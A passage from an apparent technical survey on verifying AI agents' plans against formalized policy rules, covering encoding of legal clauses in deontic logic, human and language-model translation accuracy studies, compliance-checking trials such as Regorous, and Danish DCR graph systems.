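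### When agents' plans are easy to check

A plan for one customer request is usually much smaller than a company's business process. The airline cancellation plan that He and colleagues describe has two traces, and a plan with a dozen calls and a few early exits might have ten. Checking each trace is feasible, even with formulas and compensation.

However, agents have less time for checking than analysts do. An analyst checks a process once, before the company adopts it, and can wait the roughly 40 seconds that Governatori reports for the largest process in an industrial test. An agent may write a new plan for every request while a customer waits.

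A checker can save much of this time by merging traces that reach the same step with the same relevant facts, as many model checkers do. The retailer's rules depend on about seven facts: whether the refund is late, large, approved or already paid, whether the product is on recall, whether the account has a fraud flag, and whether finance has a report. Seven yes-or-no facts have 128 combinations, so in a plan without parallel calls the checker needs to consider at most 128 states at each step, multiplied by the number of possible statuses of the open obligations, no matter how many traces reach that step. The problem is still hard in theory because each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, but a refund policy may never involve enough facts for this to matter.

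A plan with a loop that retries a payment until it succeeds has a different trace for every number of attempts, so a program that lists every trace never finishes. Limiting the agent to three attempts solves this problem. Merging also helps if the rules depend on a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, because further attempts eventually produce only states that the checker has already examined.

Several agents working at once bring back the problem of parallel tasks. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues note that a process model can represent a collection of agents' plans. By their formula, three agents with ten calls each can interleave them in about 5.6 trillion ways. Merging reduces this to 1,331 combinations of positions, since each agent has completed between zero and ten calls. With twenty agents, there are more than 10²⁰ combinations even after merging. The retailer can avoid most of this growth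 by checking agents separately when they work on unrelated orders, but not when they share data. If two agents both confirm that an order has not been refunded and then both pay, each plan is correct on its own but the customer receives the refund twice.

Rules over unbounded data are the hardest case. A limit on one refund needs a single comparison, but a limit on a customer's total refunds this year depends on a running sum that can take any value. A loop that changes the sum may never return to an earlier state, so merging identical states no longer guarantees that the check will finish. Rules about pairs of records also take a lot of computation if the checker makes a separate copy of the rule for each pair, since 1,000 orders produce a million copies. If a plan can use unrestricted loops and arithmetic, it is a general computer program, and no algorithm can decide every question about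 what such programs do.

A company checking a business process has to work with it largely as it is, whereas the retailer can dictate the form of its agent's plans. It can require early exits, limit every loop and forbid parallel calls on the same order. These restrictions barely limit what a refund agent can do, and they keep most checks small. If a check still runs out of time, the checker should treat the plan as unverified and request a simpler one from the agent.

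## Turning policy text into formal rules

A proof of compliance shows that a plan satisfies the formal rules, which may differ from the written policy. Translating policy text into formal rules is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder encodes only four or five pages a day, with serious concerns about burnout, and they note that an experiment by Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) confirmed this rate. A language model can draft rules much faster, but someone still has to establish that the draft means the same as the policy, and even trained people encode the same text differently.

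### One clause, step by step

Under the telecommunications code's clause on closing complaints, 8.2.1(a)(xiv), a supplier may do so only with the consumer's consent or after complying with clause 8.2.1(c), (d) or (e). Encoding it in defeasible deontic logic takes five steps:

1. Split the text into short passages. Single articles of the code can run to four or five pages, and a coder or a model that encodes a whole article at once easily overlooks something.
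2. Choose the atoms, the basic statements that are either true or false. Here they are "complaint", "consent", "close" and one atom for compliance with each of the three other clauses.
3. Decide what each part of the passage obliges, forbids or permits. The word "only" makes this clause a ban on closing complaints, with four exceptions that permit it.
4. Write the conditions. The exceptions are alternatives, so each needs its own rule. A single rule that joined them with "and" would permit closing only if all four applied.
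5. Record which rules are exceptions to which. Here every permission prevails over the ban.

The result is:

- **c₀:** complaint ⇒_O ¬close
- **c₁:** complaint, consent ⇒_P close
- **c₂:** complaint, complied_c ⇒_P close
- **c₃:** complaint, complied_d ⇒_P close
- **c₄:** complaint, complied_e ⇒_P close
- **Priorities:** c₁ > c₀, c₂ > c₀, c₃ > c₀ and c₄ > c₀

Horner and colleagues left priorities out of their study because few passages in their data needed them. As with R1 and R2, a checker that blocks only proven violations does not need priorities, but without them a checker that requires proof of permission would block every closure, even one the consumer had agreed to.

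One faulty encoding includes the four permissions but omits c₀. Each of its rules is correct, but none forbids closing a complaint, so an agent could close every complaint on file without violating them. Another mistake, which occurred with an early version of the researchers' prompt, turned c₁ into an obligation, so a supplier would have to close any complaint as soon as the consumer consented.

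### How often human coders agree

To judge machine translations fairly, we need to know how well people do the same task. In *Encoding Legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024) asked three legally trained research assistants to encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act in Turnip, a programming language based on defeasible deontic logic. The three already worked together on a project to encode legislation, but their programming experience varied.

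In the first week, the coders encoded four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as fair dealing for research or study, without any contact with each other. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on key atoms and then separately encoded three other sections of the Act. Each coder had up to 7.5 hours a week for the encoding.

A program then compared the coders in pairs. For each pair, it divided the number of atoms or rules the two coders had in common by the average number they had produced. The researchers ran the comparison again after cleaning the files by standardizing spelling and tense, removing words such as "the", and repairing rules that would not run. The table gives the average over the three pairs.

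| | Week 1: no contact | Week 2: agreed atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared atoms, original files | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Shared rules, original files | 0% | 1.0% |
| Shared atoms, cleaned files | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Shared rules, cleaned files | 16.9% (pairs: 11% to 29%) | 38.7% (pairs: 27% to 53%) |

The cleaned figures, which Horner and colleagues describe as agreement in meaning, may understate how often the coders agreed. The cleaning dealt mainly with form, and the program still compared text, so it could count two equivalent rules as different. The effect of the meeting is also uncertain because the second week's sections may have been easier to encode consistently. With only three coders, the exact percentages are a poor guide to other teams' results, but the experiment does show that competent people can produce very different rules from the same text.

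Many of the differences came from how finely the coders divided the text. For the research exception, one coder used a single atom for "research or study", while another used eight, separating research from study and teaching from lecturing. In the first week, the three coders produced 47, 60 and 106 atoms for the same provisions.

### Why there may be no single correct encoding

Some differences are harmless. "If A or B, then C" has the same effect as the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", and a solver can confirm this.

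Another difference affects the result only when facts are missing. One section of the Copyright Act grants a rental right for literary works "other than a computer program". One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the right. Another wrote a general rule granting the right and an exception for computer programs that overrides it. Witt and colleagues consider both encodings technically sound, and the two give the same result whenever the facts are complete. But if nobody has recorded whether a work is a program, only the second encoding grants the right. Agents often work with incomplete records, so the choice of encoding can decide whether a plan passes.

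Coders can also disagree about what the law means. An Australian court has considered separately whether an activity was "research" and whether it was "study", which suggests that the single atom "research or study" is too coarse. A coder could not have learned this from the text of the Act alone.

Horner and colleagues point out that only courts can interpret a law authoritatively, and only for provisions that come up in a dispute. Most provisions therefore have no official interpretation to check an encoding against. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that people once saw encoding law as largely literal translation, but that researchers now question this view and are looking for better ways to interpret the law as they encode it.

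An organization can resolve ambiguities in its internal rules because it wrote them. R3, for example, does not specify whether its $500 limit applies to each payment or to each order. If it applies to each payment, an agent could refund $800 in two payments of $400 without asking anyone. The retailer can decide that the limit applies to each order and correct both the policy text and the formal rule. It has no such authority over consumer law, so a lawyer should approve that part of the encoding.

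### What language models got right and wrong

Horner and colleagues tested eight OpenAI and DeepSeek models, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on clauses 8.2.1(a) to (c) of the telecommunications code. Their prompt explained the steps and gave three worked examples. They compared the results with an expert encoding that contains 69 atoms and 52 rules.

They also scored each passage directly. A rule earns one point each for valid syntax, correct meaning, the right choice between obligation and permission, suitable conditions and clear atom names, checked in that order. Scoring stops at the first failure, so a rule with unsuitable conditions earns three points. The passage's score is the average over its rules, halved if they leave out part of the text. This is lenient on incomplete encodings, since the version of the complaint clause without c₀ could score 50% although it forbids nothing.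 A stricter score counts only passages with no errors.

The models correctly labeled every atom they produced as an obligation, permission or prohibition, whereas the small model in PolicyKG often mistook permissions for obligations. The same models were much less successful at reproducing whole rules. In the table, precision is the share of a model's items that match the expert encoding, and recall is the share of the expert items that the model found.

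| Compared item | Best precision | Best recall |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 86.2% | 84.1% |
| Rules with a matching conclusion | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| Rules with matching conditions and conclusion | 80.6% | 69.2% |

No set-up had both the highest precision and the highest recall for whole rules. GPT-4o had the highest precision when it received all the passages at once, but it wrote only 36 rules. Of these, 29 matched the expert encoding, so it missed 23 of the 52 expert rules. Several set-ups tied for the highest recall, with 36 matches each. One was o3 working on one passage at a time, but 21 of its 57 rules matched nothing in the expert encoding.

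An older method by Dragoni and colleagues, which used fixed parsing rules, had a precision of 58.5% and a recall of 66.7% on the same clauses. The two studies counted the expert rules differently, so the comparison is rough.

The matching method scores the models somewhat too low. It pairs each expert rule with at most one generated rule, so a model loses points if it correctly splits one rule into several. The expert encoding also has gaps. Clause 8.2.1(b) requires a supplier to explain its internal priorities to consumers who are dissatisfied with its timeframes or who ask for urgent treatment. The expert rules cover only the first group. Some models covered both groups, and the comparison counted their additional rules as errors.

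The models had particular trouble using atoms consistently. The experts always wrote "resolvable15Days", but most models switched between names such as "resolveIn15Days" and "resolvedBy15Days", which a rule engine treats as unrelated facts. When given a list of the names they had already used, the models reused names where they did not belong. When the researchers had one model choose the atoms and another write the rules, the choice of atoms caused most of the errors. The human coders had the same problem, which is probably why the two-hour meeting about atoms helped them.

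These figures come from the study's first version. Horner and colleagues later added a step in which a model refines its first draft, made the scoring stricter and tested newer models. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so current models would probably match more of the rules. But better models cannot remove the disagreements about interpretation, and an organization still needs a way to find errors in its own rules.

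### How newer systems check their translations

The simplest way to check translated rules is to look for formal defects. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and written policy into policy-as-code (rules that a program can enforce), written in the Cedar language. Ordinary software checks each draft for invalid syntax, references to things missing from the agent's tools, contradictions and rules that can never take effect. A second language model then judges whether the draft matches the original text. The first model receives any problems found and tries again.

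Mondl and colleagues applied this method to an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. Hong and colleagues, who wrote the policy, had encoded only 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded agent runs against their own rules. In ordinary tasks where the agent tried to change a record, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of runs, which they attribute to their broader coverage of the policy.

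But a rule set that blocked every change would score 100%. Two of the generated rules, which require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change, fired 416 times each. Perhaps the agents did skip these steps, since the original benchmark had no safety policy. The test cannot distinguish a correct rule from one that is too strict, so it does not measure the translation's error rate. To measure that, someone would have to label a sample of actions as allowed or forbidden under the written policy, then count the allowed actions the rules block and the forbidden ones they permit.

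A second check is to compare several translations of the same sentence. Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, had a large language model translate each sentence ten times and used a solver to group the logically equivalent results. If one group is clearly the largest, the method picks a translation from it. If the result is less clear, a language model chooses between the two largest groups. If the translations disagree widely, the method merges the top two or discards the sentence. It then trains a smaller, cheaper model on the selected translations.

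This training helped considerably, but the resulting model was still unreliable. On FOLIO, a benchmark of general logical statements, its first translation was equivalent to the reference in 44% of cases, up from 16% before training. At least one of ten attempts was equivalent in 55% of cases, up from 22%. The model has only 7 billion parameters and is far weaker than a leading model, and FOLIO does not consist of company policies. These rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a strong model would translate the retailer's five rules.

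*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) applies the same idea to privacy policies, but uses several different language models instead of repeated attempts by one. Each model independently extracts what data a service collects, why, who receives it and how long the service keeps it. The system then checks whether the answers are equivalent and takes a majority vote. Voting removes occasional errors, but it does not help if most of the models misread a sentence in the same way.

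Examples can reveal errors that agreement misses. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system that checks contracts against a company's negotiating policy and tests each of its rules on an example. A language model first turns each guideline into a logical formula and a set of true-or-false questions about a contract. One rule flags a clause on orally disclosed confidential information if the clause allows more than ten days for written confirmation or sets no deadline. To apply this rule, a language model determines from the contract whether the clause covers oral disclosure, whether it requires written confirmation and whether the deadline is at most ten days. A solver then applies the formula to these answers.

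To test a rule, the researchers rewrite an acceptable contract passage so that it breaks the guideline. If the rule misses the violation, a language model revises the formula or the questions. This procedure finds rules that are too weak but not rules that are too strict, because it never tests whether a rule wrongly flags an acceptable passage.

Malik and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 95 guidelines and five non-disclosure agreements, a total of 475 decisions that the company's lawyers had verified. With GPT-4.1, PolicyGuard was right in 93.4% of cases and made about 31 errors. A program that approved everything would have been right in 86.5%, so the F1 for detecting violations is a better measure. PolicyGuard's F1 was 73.7%, compared with 42.9% for the best method that just asked GPT-4.1 for a verdict. The errors include both misread contracts and faulty rules, so the error rate of the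 rules alone is unknown.

PolicyGuard was also more consistent. It gave the right answer in all ten runs for 92.1% of the decisions, 1.3 percentage points below its accuracy in a single run. For the methods based on asking for a verdict, the gap was about 7 to 9 points. Once the rules exist, a solver applies them the same way every time, so a wrong rule also produces the same wrong answer in every run.

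The most direct check compares a formula with the sentence it came from. *FOL-Proof* (2026) derives possible readings of a sentence by linguistic analysis and certifies a translation only if it is logically equivalent to one of them. Otherwise it rejects the translation or reports that the check was inconclusive. The certificate depends on the assumption that every derived reading is legitimate. It also doesn't show which reading the organization intended, so if R3 had two legitimate readings, *FOL-Proof* could certify a translation of either.

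*VERAFI* (2025) describes a method by Bayless and colleagues that produces a plain-language version of each rule along with the formula. Amazon uses this method in its Automated Reasoning checks. The person responsible for the policy can review the rules without reading logic, but a reviewer who reads only the plain version could miss a discrepancy between it and the formula.

### Rules taken from existing process models

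Some organizations have detailed diagrams of their procedures but no written policy to translate. *Extracting ODRL Policies from Business Process Models* (Manab, Quaranta and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns BPMN diagrams into rules without a language model. The rules are in ODRL, a standard language for permissions, prohibitions and duties. The program removes one task at a time from the diagram and tests whether the process can still reach an end. If it cannot, the task is a duty. Otherwise the task is optional, although it may still be a duty once the process has entered a particular branch.

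The program also turns waiting into a prohibition on acting early. In a model of a self-service restaurant, for example, an employee must not hand over a meal until the guest appears. The program likewise prohibits participants from doing tasks that belong to others.

The program produced valid rules for all five models in the researchers' test, the largest of which had 30 elements. It reduced a loop in which the restaurant repeatedly calls a guest to a single duty to call, because ODRL cannot express loops. The researchers judged the other results correct, but five small models are too few to estimate an error rate.

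Rules from this method describe what an organization does, which may not be what it should do. If the retailer currently pays large refunds without asking a manager, the extracted rules will include a duty or permission to pay them but no duty to ask. An agent's plan that copied this process would pass the check but violate R3. The method is more useful for recording unwritten practices, such as which team issues refunds. The retailer could also compare the extracted rules with those from its written policy to find where practice and policy differ.

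### Valid proofs from wrong rules

A solver can prove that a plan satisfies a set of rules even if those rules are wrong. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of a reversed "greater than" sign. The faulty formula is still valid and satisfiable, so the solver returns the same verdict as for the correct one. If the sign in R3 were reversed, the retailer's agent would need approval for refunds below $500 but could pay $800 without it, and the proof that its plan complies with the reversed rule would still be correct.

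Errors of this kind caused harm in Australia's "robodebt" programme, which automatically compared welfare recipients' records and demanded repayment of supposed overpayments. Because the programme's rules misrepresented the law, the government raised hundreds of thousands of incorrect debts, which led to a class action settlement worth more than $1.8 billion.

Some errors are much easier to notice than others. The table applies four of them to the retailer's policy.

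| Error | Example | Effect on the checker | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Nobody encodes R5 | Approves refunds to accounts flagged for fraud | Nobody, until an audit or a loss |
| Lost exception | Nobody encodes R2 | Blocks late refunds for recalled products | Customers, who complain |
| Unlinked term in a ban | R5 refers to "flagged", but the account tool reports "fraud_hold" | Never applies R5 | Nobody, until an audit or a loss |
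| Unlinked term in a permission | R2 refers to "recalled", but the product record says "safety_notice" | Never applies R2 | Customers, who complain |

The second and fourth errors make the agent less useful, but employees can correct its decisions when customers complain. The first and third are more dangerous because they let plans that violate policy pass. A company that tests its rules only on legitimate requests will find the errors that block those requests but miss these more dangerous ones.

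Cross-references often leave terms unlinked. In the study by Horner and colleagues, the models created suitable atoms for compliance with clauses 8.2.1(c), (d) and (e), but did not use them when encoding those clauses. The atoms therefore never became true, and three of the four permissions to close a complaint could never apply. A simple program can find such errors by listing every term in a rule's condition that no tool, record or other rule can supply. Horner and colleagues suggest going over the finished rules again to repair references, and adding a step to merge atoms with similar meanings.

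Even a low error rate per rule becomes a problem in a long policy. If each rule had an independent 95% chance of being correct, all 52 rules in a set would be correct only about 7% of the time. At 99% per rule, the figure would be 59%. The retailer has only five rules, so a person can review them all. For a long policy, people need help finding the rules that deserve attention.

One way to find them is to have two people or models formalize the policy separately, using an agreed list of atoms, and then ask a solver for a case where the two versions disagree. If one version of R3 requires approval for refunds above $500 and the other for refunds of $500 or more, the solver would return a refund of exactly $500, and the retailer could say whether it needs approval without reading either formula. Past decisions can serve as further tests if they include refusals as well as approvals. The solver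 would not detect a rule that both versions omit, so someone should also check that each sentence of the policy has a rule or a reason for not having one.

### Vague words

Some words cannot be translated precisely into formal rules. The Copyright Act allows "fair dealing" with a work and requires "sufficient acknowledgment" when a news report uses it. The telecommunications code requires suppliers to resolve complaints fairly. Legislators often choose such words deliberately, so that courts can apply them to situations nobody foresaw. Formal rules can include an atom called "fair", but they do not determine when it is true.

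The coders in the study by Witt and colleagues marked such atoms with an asterisk and noted that a person had to interpret them. But a program that checks an agent's plan needs a value for each atom or a way to proceed without one.

An organization can replace the vague word with a stricter, precise condition. If the retailer had to offer customers a "fair" remedy for defective products, it could decide that a full refund within 14 days always counts as fair. The checker could then approve plans that meet this condition and refer all others to an employee. The condition must be strict enough that every remedy that meets it is fair. A lawyer still has to make that legal judgement, but only once.

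A language model could instead judge each case, much as PolicyGuard uses one to answer questions about contracts. This covers more cases, but the proof then shows only that the plan complies if the model's judgement is correct. For a decision that is expensive or hard to reverse, it is better to make the judgement a step in the plan. The agent asks an employee whether the proposed remedy is fair, carries it out if so, and otherwise offers something else or hands over the case. The checker can verify both branches before the agent starts.

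## The record of compliance checking in organizations

Researchers have tried translating the rules of a telecommunications company, hospitals, insurers and public agencies into logic and comparing the organizations' procedures with them. At least one trial found breaches that the company's own analysts had missed, but few trials studied an organization that used the method in its daily work.

### The telecommunications test of 2012

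Australia's telecommunications code took effect on September 1, 2012, and from April 2013 operators had to attest every year that they complied. In May and June 2012, Governatori used Regorous to check the complaint procedures of one company subject to the code.

The team translated the code's section on complaints, which has about 100 clauses, by hand. The code defines about 120 terms separately. The translation has 176 rules, 33 of which only define terms for the others, with 223 atoms and 7 priorities. Priorities were also rare in the university policies that PolicyKG processed.

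The table shows the types of obligation in the translation. An obligation that arises under two different conditions counts once in the second column and twice in the third.

| Type | Distinct obligations | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | 5 | 5 |
| Achievement, total | 90 | 110 |
| Achievement, preemptive | 41 | 46 |
| Achievement, non-preemptive | 49 | 64 |
| Achievement, non-perdurant | 5 | 7 |
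| Maintenance | 11 | 13 |
| Prohibition | 7 | 9 |

Of the 90 achievement obligations, 85 are perdurant, meaning they remain in force after a violation, and the other 5 lapse. A company that misses a deadline therefore nearly always still has to do what the code required.

The company had no formal process models, so the researchers drew them up with company experts, who knew the code but had never worked with such models. They first modelled the existing procedures, and Regorous found several areas that did not comply with the new code. The company already knew about some of these, but others were new to its business analysts and turned out to be genuine. The team then corrected the models and added a few procedures that the code newly required.

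This produced six models, and Regorous could check five of them in seconds. The largest had 41 tasks and 12 decision points, 11 with two branches and one with three. Its shortest path had 6 tasks and its longest had 33, including two loops. Regorous took about 40 seconds to check it on a laptop. If each decision is taken once, there are at most 2¹¹ × 3 = 6,144 combinations, so the test is little evidence of how Regorous would perform on processes like the SAP model, which has billions of possible executions.

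The breaches that the analysts had not known about are the best evidence in the study, because the analysts worked with the procedures and had good reason to look for problems before the first attestation. Governatori does not report how many breaches there were. Nobody audited the procedures independently, so the rates of missed violations and false alarms are unknown. The preparation, rather than the software, may also have revealed some of the breaches. Anyone who reads a code clause by clause and draws every step of a procedure will notice gaps, and the study had no comparison group that did this without the software.

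The models also came from the experts' descriptions, so the test could not show whether staff handled complaints as described. It involved only one company, and the researcher who reported the results had helped develop both the method and the tool.

### Patient consent at a hospital in Turin

Regorous has also been tried in health care. In *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health*, Amantea, Robaldo and colleagues (2021) applied it to a service of the Città della Salute e della Scienza hospital in Turin that treats some acutely ill patients at home. A case manager first talks to the doctor, the patient and the caregiver and assesses whether the service is suitable. The patient or caregiver then signs several documents, including a consent form for the use of personal data, and the hospital registers the patient.

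The researchers encoded part of the General Data Protection Regulation in three steps:

1. A maintenance obligation forbids processing personal data at any time.
2. Consent permits processing, and this permission overrides the ban.
3. Once someone has given consent, the hospital must be able to demonstrate it from then on.

Amantea and colleagues also encoded other grounds for processing personal data, such as a contract or the patient's vital interests. The admission process does not use these, but other hospital processes do, so a hospital can keep one file of rules for all its processes. They suggest that the legal department could maintain this file while the logistics department maintains the process diagrams.

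When the researchers annotated the consent task with both "GiveConsent" and "Proc" (processing), Regorous accepted the process. With "Proc" alone, it reported a violation of the ban.

The result therefore depends on where the analyst puts the annotations. The case manager collects clinical and cognitive information several tasks before the consent form. The researchers' vocabulary defines processing as any operation on personal data, which seems to include collecting it. If an analyst annotated those earlier tasks with "Proc" and gave no other legal ground, the same process would fail the check, but the logic cannot detect a missing annotation.

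A patient can also withdraw consent by telling a nurse while a laboratory is working on the same case. The treatment branch of the process then has the right information, but the laboratory branch does not. Amantea and colleagues use this example to explain why a checker has to consider parallel branches together.

The study shows that the encoding works on a real hospital's process, but it does not measure accuracy or time saved. Governatori co-wrote it, so it is also not an independent test of Regorous.

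### What the systematic reviews found

Single trials could be unrepresentative. López and Hildebrandt reviewed the wider literature, narrowing 5,018 search results to 46 studies that use formal methods to check processes against laws or policies. They rated each study's technology readiness on a scale from 1 to 9, with most levels grouped in pairs.

| Level | Evidence in the study | Number of studies |
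|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Theory without experiments | 18 |
| 3–4 | Tests on artificial examples | 11 |
| 5–6 | Tests on real data, outside normal operations | 11 |
| 7–8 | Tests in an operational setting | 6 |
| 9 | Validated use over a longer period | 0 |

They placed a 2015 paper on Regorous at level 5–6. Three of the six studies at level 7–8 checked records of completed work. One compared 1,207 cases from a Dutch intensive care unit with a medical guideline on tube feeding. Another, a study of five Dutch municipalities, examined 1,408 building-permit cases. These audits support the claim that formal rules can find violations in real data, but they are weaker evidence that the rules can check a process before anyone runs it.

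One of the other studies at this level covers family allowances in Luxembourg, which involve more than 160,000 people, but its software calculates benefits from the legislation and has no conventional process model to check.

Some of the 46 studies also share test material. Three use the Australian telecommunications code, and at least six refer to the same loan-approval process from COMPAS, a European research project. Only 21 studies translated an actual regulatory document, and none reported formalizing a whole law. López and Hildebrandt found no shared set of laws, processes and known violations for comparing the tools, so the results of different studies are hard to combine.

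Few of the intended users took part in the studies. Twenty-six studies gave no evidence that anyone had used the proposed method. Ten studies involved compliance specialists, such as lawyers or compliance officers, and very few had lawyers among their authors. Empirical validation was the most common topic named for future work.

The review may underestimate practical use. It covers only peer-reviewed publications up to September 2017 that match terms such as "formal method", and the ratings exclude later versions of the tools. A company that used a checker every day without publishing anything would not appear. The empty row at level 9 therefore shows only that the review found no published evidence of such use.

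The 2018 survey by Hashmi and colleagues does not fill this gap, because their search ended in December 2015. They also excluded industry case studies and papers with fewer than five citations, so they were unlikely to find evidence of routine use. The survey does explain what the methods still lacked. The number of new approaches was falling, but Hashmi and colleagues concluded that the problem was not solved. Of the seven frameworks they compared, only Process Compliance Language, which Governatori helped to develop, could represent all ten normative concepts on their list, and even it could not represent a norm nested inside another norm.

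*Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (2025) describes a similar situation in government offices, which have automated the registration of cases and communication about them, while civil servants still make much of each decision by hand. Its tool reasons about which norms apply to a case. The paper evaluates the tool against requirements gathered from users. This is a better test of usefulness than an invented example, but it does not show whether civil servants make fewer legal errors with the tool.

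### Rules that run the case in Denmark

The strongest claim of routine use concerns Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graphs, a language in which the rules directly control how a case proceeds. López and Hildebrandt report that Danish government institutions use DCR technology widely, and they place it at level 9, which none of the 46 studies reached.

A DCR graph consists of activities and the relations between them. A condition requires one activity to happen before another. A response makes one activity obligatory once another has happened, possibly by a deadline. Two other relations add an activity to the case or remove it. Activities that the graph neither forbids nor requires are optional. A program called an engine records which activities have happened, which are obligatory and which are currently part of the case, and offers users only the activities the rules permit.

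Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*, illustrate this with Danish grants for students with disabilities. Part of the official guideline becomes a graph with five activities, which works as follows:

1. The case manager asks the applicant for more medical information. Setting a deadline is now both possible and obligatory.
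2. The case manager sets a date. The applicant now has to send the information by then.
3. If the applicant sends it in time, the deadline no longer has any effect. If the applicant asks for an extension instead, the case manager must decide on the deadline again.
4. If the applicant does neither, the engine records on the chosen date that the deadline has expired. The applicant can then no longer send the information or ask for more time.

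A DCR graph is both the process model and the rules, so this method, unlike Regorous, does not need to compare the two. López and Hildebrandt consider this an advantage, since nobody has to match the terms of a law to the tasks in a diagram. But the design also limits what the Danish experience can show about agents. Even if every Danish agency used DCR graphs, that would mainly be evidence for controlling each step as it happens, and would not show that organizations can verify a complete plan in advance.

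The engine can prevent a case manager from deciding too early, but it cannot make the case manager set a deadline. A badly designed graph can also reach a deadlock, in which an activity is still obligatory but the rules permit no activity. Designers can test some types of graph for deadlocks before using them.

It is uncertain how widely Danish agencies use the technology. *DisCoveR* (2020) reports that the developers integrated the DCR engine into WorkZone, a case-management product that over 70% of Danish central government institutions use. That figure covers all institutions with WorkZone, including any that run no cases on a DCR graph.

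The other evidence comes from people close to the technology. López and Hildebrandt describe the vendor, DCR Solutions, as a spin-off of their own research project. Chalkidis and colleagues also report successful deployment in Danish public agencies and cite a 2017 case study, but López, Hildebrandt and an employee of DCR Solutions are among the co-authors. Neither paper gives the number of agencies or cases, or compares errors before and after an agency adopted the system. Integration into a commercial product makes some real use very likely, which is more than the published record shows for Regorous, but the claim that the system is "widely used" still relies on the developers' own statements.

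The developers acknowledge that problems remain. According to Chalkidis and colleagues, graphs with more than 20 to 30 activities become difficult to understand and manage. Current tools for turning text into graphs capture only the most basic elements and ignore data, so they would miss a condition such as "above $500". The paper's newer chatbot, which lets citizens answer a DCR graph's questions in their own words, is a prototype that the researchers still plan to evaluate, starting with synthetic cases.

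### Why adoption stayed limited, and what changes with agents

The reviews identified obstacles from published research and did not ask companies why they decided against these tools, so their explanations are plausible but unproven. Several of the obstacles would be smaller for an agent than for a company's staff.

The first cost is encoding the regulation, which people had to do by hand in 41 of the 46 studies that López and Hildebrandt reviewed. The telecommunications company needed 176 rules to check six models, and a consultant could perhaps have reviewed those six diagrams for less money. But an agent may write a new plan for every customer, so the retailer would pay for its rules once and use them for thousands of plans.

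Encoding also requires people who understand the policy. López and Hildebrandt suggest that compliance officers rarely took part because most tools expect them to know a mathematical logic. Some researchers have replaced formulas with diagrams, but Hashmi and colleagues found no empirical evidence on how usable the diagrams are. The problem is just as serious for agents, because software developers usually build the agent, while finance and fraud staff are responsible for R3 and R5. Those staff may never see the formal versions unless the retailer requires their approval before deployment.

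Describing the tasks also takes work. In 29 of the 46 studies, people modelled the processes by hand, and a checker like Regorous also needs the effects of every task. An agent writes its own plan in a form that software can read, so nobody has to model it by hand. The retailer can also describe each tool once and reuse the description in every plan. This works well for a refund tool, whose main effect is always the same, but badly for an email tool, whose effects depend on what the email says. The description may record only that the call informs the customer, but a particular email could promise a refund that R1 forbids or reveal another customer's address. As in the Turin example, the checker would miss an effect that nobody had recorded.

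Changes in the law are another reason a company might hesitate to invest in formal rules. Only six of the 46 studies supported such changes, and those six did not cover cases already in progress under the old law. Hashmi and colleagues recommend keeping the structure of the formal rules close to that of the legal text, so that a change to one clause affects only the corresponding rules. The retailer has an easier task than a company with a large collection of approved process models, because once someone updates the rules, the checker applies them to every new plan. But if an agent waits two days for a manager's approval and the refund policy changes in the meantime, its application should check the remaining steps again before it continues. Someone also has to notice the change, because a checker with outdated rules will keep approving plans as before.

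Finally, people often do not work the way the model prescribes, so a hospital can have a correct diagram on file while its staff do something else. López and Hildebrandt found no evidence that compliance by design had led to compliant executions, and no study in which the software that ran the process included such a method. Staff in health care and public services also need discretion because cases differ.

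An agent's developer can reduce this obstacle more than the others by permitting only the steps in the approved plan. But if something unexpected happens, such as a failed payment, and the plan has no branch for it, the agent must either stop or improvise. If the application lets it improvise, the retailer, like the hospital, has an approved plan that no longer describes the work. The application should therefore stop the agent and require a new plan, which the checker can examine before the agent makes another call.

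## Verifying a whole plan before the first tool call

Plan verification means proving, before an agent calls any tool, that every trace of its plan satisfies the formal rules. Compliance checkers for business processes do something similar, and most of their inputs have a counterpart in an agent's plan.

| Business process | Agent | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tool call | Refund the price of an order |
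| Effect annotation | Tool contract | Afterwards, the order counts as refunded |
| Exclusive choice | Guard, a condition on earlier results | If the amount is above $500, ask a manager |
| Process model | Plan | Look-up, approval, refund and email, with every branch |

A tool contract specifies what must be true before a call (the precondition) and what is true afterwards (the postcondition). It also restricts the call's arguments and has to cover every result the tool might return. An effect annotation only lists what a finished task adds to the state.

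A verifier can accept a bad plan if the tools' contracts are too loose. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt. The agent plans a single call that deletes every text file. If the deletion tool's contract promises only that matching files will be gone, and the goal requires only that those two files be gone, the verifier accepts the plan. It rejects the plan once the conditions also state which files must remain. Similarly, if the retailer's refund tool also cancelled the customer's warranty but its contract mentioned only the money, the verifier could not check the cancellation against any rule.

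### Where agents differ from business processes

A company may use one process model for years, but an agent writes a new plan for each request, and sometimes for each customer message. Nobody reads these plans before they run, so a fault the checker misses can reach the customer.

Plans also depend on tool results that aren't known before execution, such as the price of the order. The checker has to prove that the plan complies whatever those results are.

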